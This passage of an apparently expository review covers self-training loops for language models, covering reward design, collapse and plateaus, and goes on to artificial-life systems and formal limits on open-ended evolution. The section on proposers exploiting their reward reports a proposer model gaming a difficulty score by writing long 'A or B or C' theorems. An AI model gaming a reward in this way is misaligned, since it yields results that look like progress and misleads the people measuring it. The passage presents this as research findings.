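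If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0.2 when nine in ten do. But agreement is not correctness. A question on which half of the answers share the same mistake also earns the full reward.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model that scored about 42.6 before training. Huang and colleagues used another language model, Gemini, to judge how many of the majority answers were right.

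| Round | Average mathematics score | Majority answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth undid more than two rounds of progress. The questions became harder. The solver from round 1 answered 59 per cent of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47 per cent of the third's. Harder questions also made the majority answer less reliable, so by round 3 about half of the answers the solver learned from were wrong.

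Huang and colleagues doubt that these errors are the main cause of the decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first round, when 71 per cent of its majority answers were still right. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may lose diversity or amplify its biases. The comparison is inconclusive, because fewer errors may be enough to harm a small model. Using one model for both roles gave worse results, with its score peaking at 47.3 in the first round and falling thereafter.

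### How proposers exploit their reward

Even a perfect checker does not guarantee useful problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* describes a loop for proving theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The solver had 3,323 target theorems, and for each one it had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem. A third, frozen copy of the model, called the guide, scored this new theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was the guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

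Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long theorems whose conclusions took the form "A or B or C". Over 80 per cent of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the targets'. The solver proved more of the proposer's theorems than it did with the guide, but fewer of the targets. The proofs were all valid, so the proposer had exploited the measure of difficulty rather than the checker. But the effect on the targets was modest. Fitted curves predicted that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of them with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it, and these predictions could be off by about a percentage point.

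The result was worse when the proposer neither saw the unproved targets nor had the guide. The proposer still produced plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver was no better at proving the targets than one trained on the targets alone.

The solver can also stall the loop. With one common training method, the solver's attempts at any given theorem became nearly identical, so they usually all succeeded or all failed. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

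### Problems that only look different

Proposers that write problems in ordinary language tend to settle on a narrow range of questions. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that this happens early in training, at about the point where the solver levelled off in earlier work. The questions vary on the surface but follow a few templates. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey, explains that a model sampling from its own most probable outputs favours clean, familiar tasks unless something outside the loop corrects it.

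R-Zero's penalty does little to prevent this, because it compares only the wording of questions within a batch. The proposer can reuse an idea in new words, or return to it in the next round. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the result a "diversity illusion" and presents a system that compares questions by the skills they require, including across rounds. This system improved for five rounds, while R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three.

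Five rounds are too few to show that the problem has gone. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Diverse and five other methods for 15 rounds each, all on the same 4-billion-parameter model. STaR and SPIN are older ways of training a model on its own answers, and the plain loop has no special method for choosing problems.

| Method | Best score (round) | Score after round 15 |
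|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 (9) | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 47.6 (7) | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 45.5 |

All six rose, levelled off and then fell. R-Zero peaked much later here than in the original experiment, so the number of rounds before the peak depends heavily on the training settings.

Wang and colleagues also examined how the plain loop's solutions changed. At several points they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems.

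| Round | Correct in a single attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Between rounds 3 and 4, accuracy rose while the variety of correct solutions fell. The change was small, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that reported the same pattern. From round 4 onwards, both fell. The plain loop checked answers against the true ones instead of taking a majority vote, so a loop can decline even without wrong labels. Wrong labels may still have contributed to R-Zero's decline.

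### Selecting data by information gain

Wang and colleagues think the loops decline because each round eventually contains nothing that the previous one did not. To detect this, they train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's. If ℓ(D) is the small model's average loss per token (a word or part of a word) on data D, the "learnable information gain" of round t is

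C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1}).

If the small model's loss is 2.0 on the round it has learned and 2.3 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. If both rounds contain the same mixture of text, the gain is zero. The method gives more weight to questions and answers that the small model predicts unusually poorly. It stops training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

In all six runs, the gain fell below this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The stopping rule would have given the six methods an average score of 46.3, compared with 39.0 after all 15 rounds and 47.2 if each had stopped at its best round. A simpler rule, which stops when the score on held-out problems fails to improve for two rounds, gave 47.0. The information-gain rule has the advantage of not needing problems with known answers.

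Despite its name, the measure is closer to novelty than to learnability as Hughes and colleagues define them. Random text would score highly too.

Stopping early also protects the model, but it doesn't keep the loop going. When Wang and colleagues continued training with outside problems, chosen partly because they resembled ones the model got wrong, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6 to 55.7.

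### Why pure replacement loses diversity

A simple calculation shows how a model can lose diversity by learning only from its own output, a problem known as model collapse. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model with a fixed set of possible outputs, where output i has probability q_i. They measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ:

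V = 1 − Σ q_i².

Now draw N outputs and let the next generation copy their frequencies exactly. Pick two items from this sample at random, allowing the same item twice. With probability 1/N they are the same item, so they cannot differ. Otherwise they are independent outputs of the old model, which differ with probability V. The new generation's expected diversity is therefore (1 − 1/N)V, and after t generations it is

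(1 − 1/N)^t V.

With N = 100, about 37 per cent of the diversity remains after 100 generations. With N = 8,000, almost 99 per cent remains.

The formula assumes that each generation learns only from a sample of the previous one's output, copies it exactly and favours no output over another. Real training differs in all these respects. For samples as large as R-Zero's 8,000 questions, the formula predicts that diversity will fall by about 0.2 per cent over 15 rounds, yet the plain loop lost nearly half of its distinct correct solutions between rounds 4 and 15. These are different measures of diversity, but the gap is large enough to suggest that chance in sampling was not the main cause. A likelier cause is that training makes already probable answers even more probable.

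Keeping old data changes the result because an output that is missing from one sample can return from an earlier one. Outside data pull the model back towards their source. If a tenth of every generation comes from a fixed outside source, only 12 per cent of the original difference from that source remains after 20 generations, apart from sampling error. The difference can eventually disappear even if the outside share shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the difference remains.

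Checking answers also changes the result because outputs no longer survive by luck alone. Zenil and colleagues point out that imitation provides no direction for improvement, since a perfect imitation of a model is the same model. A reliable checker provides a direction, but it does not by itself preserve diversity, because the thousandth copy of a correct proof receives the same reward as a new proof.

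### Is collapse an engineering problem?

The full Lean system in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* is the best evidence that better design can prevent collapse. It was still improving after 200 rounds, and it took fewer than 80 to pass the limit predicted for ordinary reinforcement learning. It also proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. The share of all targets it could prove within eight attempts rose steadily, so it was not just accumulating lucky proofs while losing the ability to prove earlier targets.

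The system, which has 7 billion parameters, also proved more targets than a related model with 671 billion. This comparison favors the smaller model because it made about 1,600 attempts at each target over the run, while the larger one made four.

The run shows a slowdown rather than unlimited growth. Its predicted limit of 67.1 per cent comes from a curve that always levels off, and such predictions can be too low, as the extended runs in Avida showed. But there are only 3,323 targets, so even a perfect solver would run out. The paper also predicts that the frozen guide will be inadequate for the hardest problems, because what makes a problem useful changes as the solver improves.

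Chen and Li (2026) give some theoretical support for longer growth in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a network and prove that, if the network is well connected, a proposer and a solver can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. The result depends on assumptions about what a trained solver can prove, and the growing set need not include many important theorems. Chen and Li also propose a diversity measure because real proposers drift towards needlessly complicated theorems.

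Other designs also depend on something from outside the loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's proposer a few examples written by people. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer when training on its problem would move the solver in a direction that also helps with a set of reference problems. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that, in addition to better rewards, the system must expand its capacity and seek new information.

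The survey by Chen and colleagues finds that models improve themselves most where their work can be checked most reliably. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable check, and a model's opinion of its own work is the least. Success in Lean is therefore weak evidence that self-improvement will work for essays or conversation. *J-Zero* (2026) extends self-improvement to such tasks by training a judge alongside the proposer and solver, but the judge can also fail.

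### Do the gains carry over to other skills?

Absolute Zero trained only on code, but its largest gains were in mathematics. It gained 15.2 points there, while two other systems that started from the same 7-billion-parameter coding model but trained on coding problems chosen by people gained 3.6 and 4.6. Training on mathematics raised the average score of R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model on three tests of general reasoning from 26.3 to 31.2. Both results show some generality, though all the tests involve written problems with definite answers.

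Larger models gained more in mathematics from Absolute Zero, but the 15-round experiments suggest that longer training eventually reverses such gains. A model may also score higher by using its existing abilities more reliably. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mainly strengthens reasoning the original model could already produce. However, the Lean system beat repeated sampling from its original model, which suggests that training did more than make it more reliable.

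*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on simple two-player games, such as Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards, then tested them on mathematics and general reasoning. Scores rose on both, although the games contained no mathematics problems. The rules determine the winner and the opponent sets the difficulty, so there is no proposer that could exploit its reward.

The models may have learned something reusable, such as how to weigh probabilities, or the training may have made their existing reasoning more reliable. A control group given wins and losses at random would help separate these explanations. Better reasoning scores are not evidence of strategic competence, because the reasoning tests have no opponent. Win rates in unfamiliar games would be more direct evidence.

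## Why the systems stall

Most of the systems described so far slowed or stalled, and their designers gave different explanations. The table lists cases in which progress levelled off or never started, and shows what happened when researchers changed the system. It leaves out OMNI-EPIC and the Darwin Gödel Machine because their runs were too short to show a plateau.

| System | Measure | When it flattened | Suspected cause | Change and effect |
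|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Complexity of single programs | No lasting rise in 6 billion steps | Simple environment | A slight advantage for short programs gave higher peaks but no continued growth |
| Avida, EQU only | Populations that evolve EQU | None after 16,000 generations | No intermediate steps | With rewards for simpler operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved it |
| Avida, 77 operations | Fitness | Slowed within 200,000 generations | Not established | Another 200,000 generations took 17 of 100 runs past their predicted limits |
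| Echo | Diversity | Bounded at every setting | Unknown missing feature | Changing mutation, interaction and tax did not remove the bound |
| Geb | Complexity of the most complex agent | When only the world or only the brains grew | Size of world and brains | Raising both limits gave logarithmic growth |
| POET | Courses created and solved | After about 20,000 iterations | Limited terrain | With new terrain and a new algorithm, the count was still rising at 60,000 |
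| Enhanced POET, fixed networks | Courses created and solved | Slowed after about 13,000 iterations | Network capacity | Growing networks, trained differently, kept a steady rate |
| Hide-and-seek | Phases of strategy | After six phases | Bounded game | Removing walls gave fewer phases; new rules gave new behaviour |
| KataGo | Resistance to new adversaries | Still beatable after nine rounds | Too little exploration in self-play | A different type of network did not help |
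| AdA | Score over repeated trials | After about 13 trials | Training with at most six trials | With up to 24 trials and more memory, scores rose for longer |
| AlphaEvolve-style search | Prediction of molecular properties | At 0.797 | Model's limited knowledge | Outside research raised the score to 0.815 |
| Six self-training loops | Mathematics score | Peaked in rounds 4 to 9, then fell | No new information | Outside problems brought a small gain |

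In most of these cases some change helped, which means that few of the systems had reached an absolute limit. But no single change worked in every case, and the shape of a curve is not enough to identify the cause of a plateau. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) points out that when complexity saturates in a system like Tierra, the limit could come from the mutations, the fitness function, the environment or the programming language.

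### Limits in the world, the learner and the loop

The most common explanation is that the organisms or agents run out of new things in their world to adapt to. According to *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007), complexity in an Avida world with a single niche rises for a while, then saturates at the amount of information the niche contains. The same happens in WebWorld, a model of evolving food webs, because its list of features is fixed. Wang and colleagues identified the same limit in POET's first terrain. AdA provides some experimental support, since its larger networks kept improving only in varied worlds.

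The explanation fits Avida with 77 operations worst, because most of those populations slowed down while the great majority of the rewards were still unclaimed. Rewards are of little use if evolution cannot reach them, as the populations rewarded only for EQU also showed.

Sometimes the agents' own capacity to learn limits complexity. The best evidence comes from Geb, where enlarging the world helped less and less unless the agents' brains could grow too. *Cascade of Complexity* describes a related model in which predators attack with one string of symbols and prey defend themselves with another. However long a prey's defence string is, a predator whose attack string is one symbol longer can eat it. Complexity still reached a plateau, at a level that depended on the mutation rate and the size of the system. The pattern suggests that the limit would disappear only in an infinitely large system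 with unlimited genomes and no point mutations. A likely reason for the plateau is that longer genomes suffer more copying errors, as long programs did in Tierra.

Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the slowdown of Enhanced POET's fixed networks, because the networks that overtook them were mostly smaller.

A third possibility is that a closed loop runs out of information. The best evidence is that the self-training language models lost diversity, then improved a little when they received outside problems. However, the system for proving theorems in Lean was still improving after 200 rounds with a fixed list of targets and a proof checker. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish also found that random numbers drawn from unpredictable physical events made no clear difference to complexity. Incoming information probably matters only if,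 like a proof checker's verdict and unlike a random number, it helps the system find out what works.

### Rising costs and saturated measures

Researchers have tested those three explanations by changing a system, at least in part. Two others rest mainly on looking at the results afterwards.

Each new discovery may take more computation than the last. This fits Enhanced POET, whose later courses took longer to solve, and Geb, where each equal gain in complexity required doubling both limits. But a rising computation requirement should slow progress, not reverse it, so it cannot alone explain why the self-training models got worse with more training. One could test this explanation directly by increasing the computation at each stage in line with the estimated requirement and checking whether discoveries returned to their earlier rate.

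A plateau can also appear because the measure saturates while the system keeps changing. One example is Hash Chemistry, an artificial world in which a fixed formula assigns a fitness between 0 and 1 to any collection of particles, however large. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) describes a version without space, in which the best fitness approached 1 and could then improve only by tiny amounts, while the collections kept getting larger. An unbounded curve fitted their growth between steps 100 and 2,000 significantly better than a bounded one. Saturation cannot explain the plateau in the original POET, because a count of solved courses has no maximum.

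### Four conditions for open-ended evolution

The remaining explanation is that artificial worlds lack some mechanism that nature has. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that they think any open-ended evolutionary system must meet:

1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must not be trivial. On Earth, they must build and maintain working reproductive machinery.
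2. New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. The system must place no limit, in principle, on the size and complexity of individuals.

The first condition prevents organisms from degenerating into trivial forms. It also means that a run cannot start with random organisms, because the first organism must already meet the criterion. The second is necessary because no human designer could write an endless series of tasks. The third is needed because anyone who chose for the organisms would have to foresee opportunities that do not exist yet.

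The four conditions do not include competition or a fitness function. Soros and Stanley worry that ranking individuals against one another may eliminate some that would have led to later discoveries. They leave open whether the conditions are sufficient.

They tested the second condition in Chromaria, a flat world of coloured pixels. Each creature has an evolved shape and pattern of colours, and a neural network that senses the pixels around the front of its body. It starts at the centre of the world and has 200 time steps to move away and make one attempt to plant itself. To succeed, it must roughly match the colours it senses. The program sorts the pixels of the creature and of the ground into eight colours, compares the share of each colour, and adds up the differences, which must total less than 1.

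For example, a creature that is half red and half blue can plant on ground that is 20 per cent red and 80 per cent blue, because the two differences of 0.3 add up to 0.6, and the limit is 1. Soros and Stanley give the limit as 12.5 per cent, because they divide the total by the eight colours. But the total can never exceed 2, so just over half of the creature's colouring has to match the ground.

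At first, creatures can plant only where the original scenery suits them, mainly along a coloured border. Successful ones stay in place and reproduce in turn. Later creatures can match the colours of these planted bodies, so each new colour creates a new place to plant. In the control version, creatures could not sense one another, so these opportunities never arose. Soros and Stanley ran each version five times in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions per run.

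The creatures spread into new places and colours in every normal run and in no control run. The variance in their positions averaged 1,273 in one world, compared with 380 in its control, and 1,579 in the other, compared with 625.

Interaction clearly matters in Chromaria, but planted bodies create more places to plant, so the design almost guarantees a wider spread of positions. A single average for each run also cannot show whether new behaviour was still appearing at the end.

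Soros's later experiments supported the first three conditions. Geb gives some support to the fourth, because a limit on brain size held back complexity there. It is less clear how demanding the criterion should be, since it can be too easy and allow uninteresting organisms, or too hard and restrict the search. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) treats strictness as one way to control the speed and open-endedness of evolution, but says that little is known about how to do this.

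Hash Chemistry is the hardest case to reconcile with the four conditions. Its fitness formula is fixed and its particles make no decisions, yet its collections kept growing. One could reply that large collections with arbitrary scores are the sort of uninteresting result that the first condition should prevent. The disagreement would then be about what counts as open-ended, and experiments with Hash Chemistry could not settle it.

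### Where new possibilities come from

*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) gives an overlapping list of five requirements. Individuals must reproduce robustly and be able to have more complex offspring. Mutations must lead to other viable individuals. The medium must allow a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions, and something must keep driving evolution.

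His later paper, *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, argues that even with a continuing drive, a population will climb to a nearby peak of fitness and stay there if individuals do not interact and the rules of selection never change. Arms races can keep it moving, as can organisms that alter their surroundings. *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility* supports this point. In its model, a lineage's versatility, roughly the number of independent ways it can vary, could increase indefinitely only if the fitness landscape kept changing.

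But a population can keep changing without producing anything fundamentally new. Simulated creatures might evolve endless combinations of leg lengths and never fly. To reach new kinds of behaviour, evolution has to find what Taylor calls "door-opening" states, and he describes two ways it can do so.

One reason the systems may stall is that their parts have too few properties. In living things, a part can take on a new use if it has properties its first use didn't require. Feathers, for instance, may have kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. Most simulated parts have only the properties their programmer needed, so they can rarely take on new uses this way.

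The other depends on combinations that can do things their parts can't. Connecting batteries in a row only raises the voltage, but subroutines arranged in the right order can make a new algorithm, and a chain of amino acids can make a protein that responds to light. Even a simple addition can make new abilities possible later. The first animal with a segmented body may have been unremarkable, but segments later allowed new ways of moving.

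In nature, these possibilities were already present in physics and chemistry, and evolution only had to find them. Taylor describes Tierra's world as very impoverished by comparison. He suggests giving programs a richer world or letting them use resources on the internet. Ray tried something similar with a version of Tierra that ran across a network of computers. According to Standish, some of its programs stayed multicellular, but Ray's team did not achieve the growth in complexity they hoped for.

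Taylor also counts major transitions, such as the evolution of multicellular life, as fundamentally new. The larger wholes they produce can themselves combine. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) argues that variation, heredity and selection produce only a limited kind of evolution, and adds fission, fusion and cooperation as further requirements.

Researchers disagree about whether open-ended evolution needs major transitions. According to Packard and colleagues, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry thought that the known transitions might easily not have happened and that there may be no more. On that view, a few past transitions do not make evolution open-ended, although each can lead to many further adaptations.

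Banzhaf and colleagues doubt that a simulation with fixed code can keep producing such novelties. In Conway's Game of Life, people notice "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid, but the program only updates single cells. They think the program would have to detect a new kind of object and write new code for it.

Taylor's point about physics suggests that fixed rules need not prevent new kinds of thing from evolving, since the laws of physics did not change when cells appeared. New code may still be necessary in practice, because simulating a whole organism from its smallest parts takes an enormous amount of computation.

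### When a finite system must repeat

Some limits on open-endedness are mathematical. A closed, deterministic system with n bits must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and it then repeats itself. This usually happens much sooner.

Take five cells in a ring, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Starting from 00001, the ring goes through

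00001 → 10010 → 01100 → 11110 → 10010.

The fifth state is the same as the second, so the ring now cycles through three states forever. It has visited only four of its 32 possible states.

Adams and colleagues use this limit to define unbounded evolution. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can change the organism's rule. The organism's evolution is unbounded if its states or its rules go longer without repeating than the limit for an isolated system of the same size. They also require innovation, meaning that the organism's history could not occur in an isolated system with a fixed rule. In their six-state example, state 6 leads once to itself and later to state 4, which no fixed rule allows. Without this requirement, a small section of a large automaton could qualify just because complicated patterns kept entering from outside.

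They tested three ways of changing the rule in rings of three to seven cells. In the first, the environment had as many cells as the organism. The table shows the percentage of sampled runs that met both requirements.

| Cells in organism | Repetition limit | Rule depends on organism and environment | Rule depends only on environment | Rule changes at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 steps | 0.02% | 42.47% | 7.42% |
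| 5 | 32 steps | 3.41% | 10.43% | 2.76% |
| 7 | 128 steps | 1.06% | 0.70% | 0.00047% |

The second and third versions were much less successful with larger organisms, and neither produced a successful run with eight cells. The first version's success rate fell less with organism size and improved with a larger environment. When the environment had two and a half times as many cells as the organism, the rate was 28 per cent for three-cell organisms and 5 per cent for seven-cell ones. Adams and colleagues conclude that an organism's own state should help determine how its rules change, as happens in a cell when proteins switch genes on and off.

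These systems are tiny, and passing the limit does not make them unbounded in the ordinary sense. A four-cell organism with a ten-cell environment can run for more than 16 steps without repeating. But the cells and the eight bits that specify the organism's current rule total 22 bits, so the whole system must repeat within about 4.2 million steps. Innovation is a weak requirement, since more than 99 per cent of the runs in the second and third versions met it.

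### Open-endedness and undecidability

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) considers deterministic systems with infinitely many states, which never have to repeat a state. It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Problems that no program can solve in every case are called undecidable.

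They count a system as adapted at time t if its state M_t contains almost enough information to reconstruct its environment E:

K(E | M_t) ≤ ε,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces E when given M_t. For example, an organism that must find food on a grid is adapted if a short program can work out the food's location from the organism's genes.

A system has strong open-endedness if its complexity keeps reaching new heights without large drops along the way. One measure of complexity is sophistication, the length of the part of an object's description that captures its structure, not its random details. A random string has low sophistication because it has little structure to describe.

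They prove that if a system keeps becoming adapted and is strongly open-ended, no program can compute the full list of times at which it is adapted. Suppose a program could. Given a number i, it would find the i-th time, and running the system until then would produce its state. The same fixed program would therefore supply the structure of every adapted state, and only i would change. For infinitely many values of i, the digits of i look random and add almost no sophistication, so complexity would keep dropping back to a low level, which contradicts strong open-endedness.

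Undecidability is therefore necessary for this kind of open-endedness, but the theorem does not show that it is sufficient or how to build such a system. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give an example, adapted from work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but it would need a machine that could solve Turing's problem.

Work from 2025 looks for related behaviour in random Boolean networks, simple models of genes that switch one another on and off. Each node is on or off, and a random table determines its next state from the states of a few others. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* scores a run of T steps by

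Ω = (1/T²) Σ_j d_j k_j,

where k_j is the length of the j-th cycle the network enters and d_j is the time it spends there. Suppose that a network spends 40 of 100 steps in a cycle of length 5 and 50 in a cycle of length 10. Its score is (200 + 500)/10,000 = 0.07. A network that spends 90 steps in the first cycle scores 0.045, and if it stays there for another 100 steps the score falls to about 0.024. An ordinary deterministic network never leaves its first cycle, so its score tends to zero. Pure noise also scores close to zero, because it never stays in any pattern.

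The experiments ran networks of 100 nodes for a million steps. When all nodes updated together and had few connections, occasional switches between sets of rules gave the highest scores. In densely connected networks, rules that depended on the states of other nodes worked better. Constant random changes to the rules scored poorly. When the nodes updated in a random order and the number of connections varied more, switching between sets of rules lost its advantage and its score collapsed towards zero.

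These results show that the kind of variability matters, but they do not test the theorem about undecidability. The networks have a finite number of states, and according to the paper, Ω must eventually approach zero in any such system.

### Why the formal limits rarely matter

The repetition limit usually can't explain real plateaus, because they occur far too early. Ray's Tierra had a memory of 60,000 instructions of five bits each, or 300,000 bits. The limit for the memory alone is 2^300,000 steps, a number with more than 90,000 digits. Standish's run lasted 6 billion steps.

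A system can repeat long before its limit, as the ring of five cells did. But even if Tierra jumped between states as if at random, it would typically take about the square root of 2^300,000 steps to repeat, a number with more than 45,000 digits. Tierra's programs did not repeat exactly in Standish's run either. New types kept appearing, but they were no more complex than the old ones.

The undecidability theorem applies even less directly to the experiments, because it concerns an infinite list of adaptation times. A program can produce any finite list by storing it, so no finite run can violate the theorem. A plateau after 20,000 iterations therefore needs another explanation.
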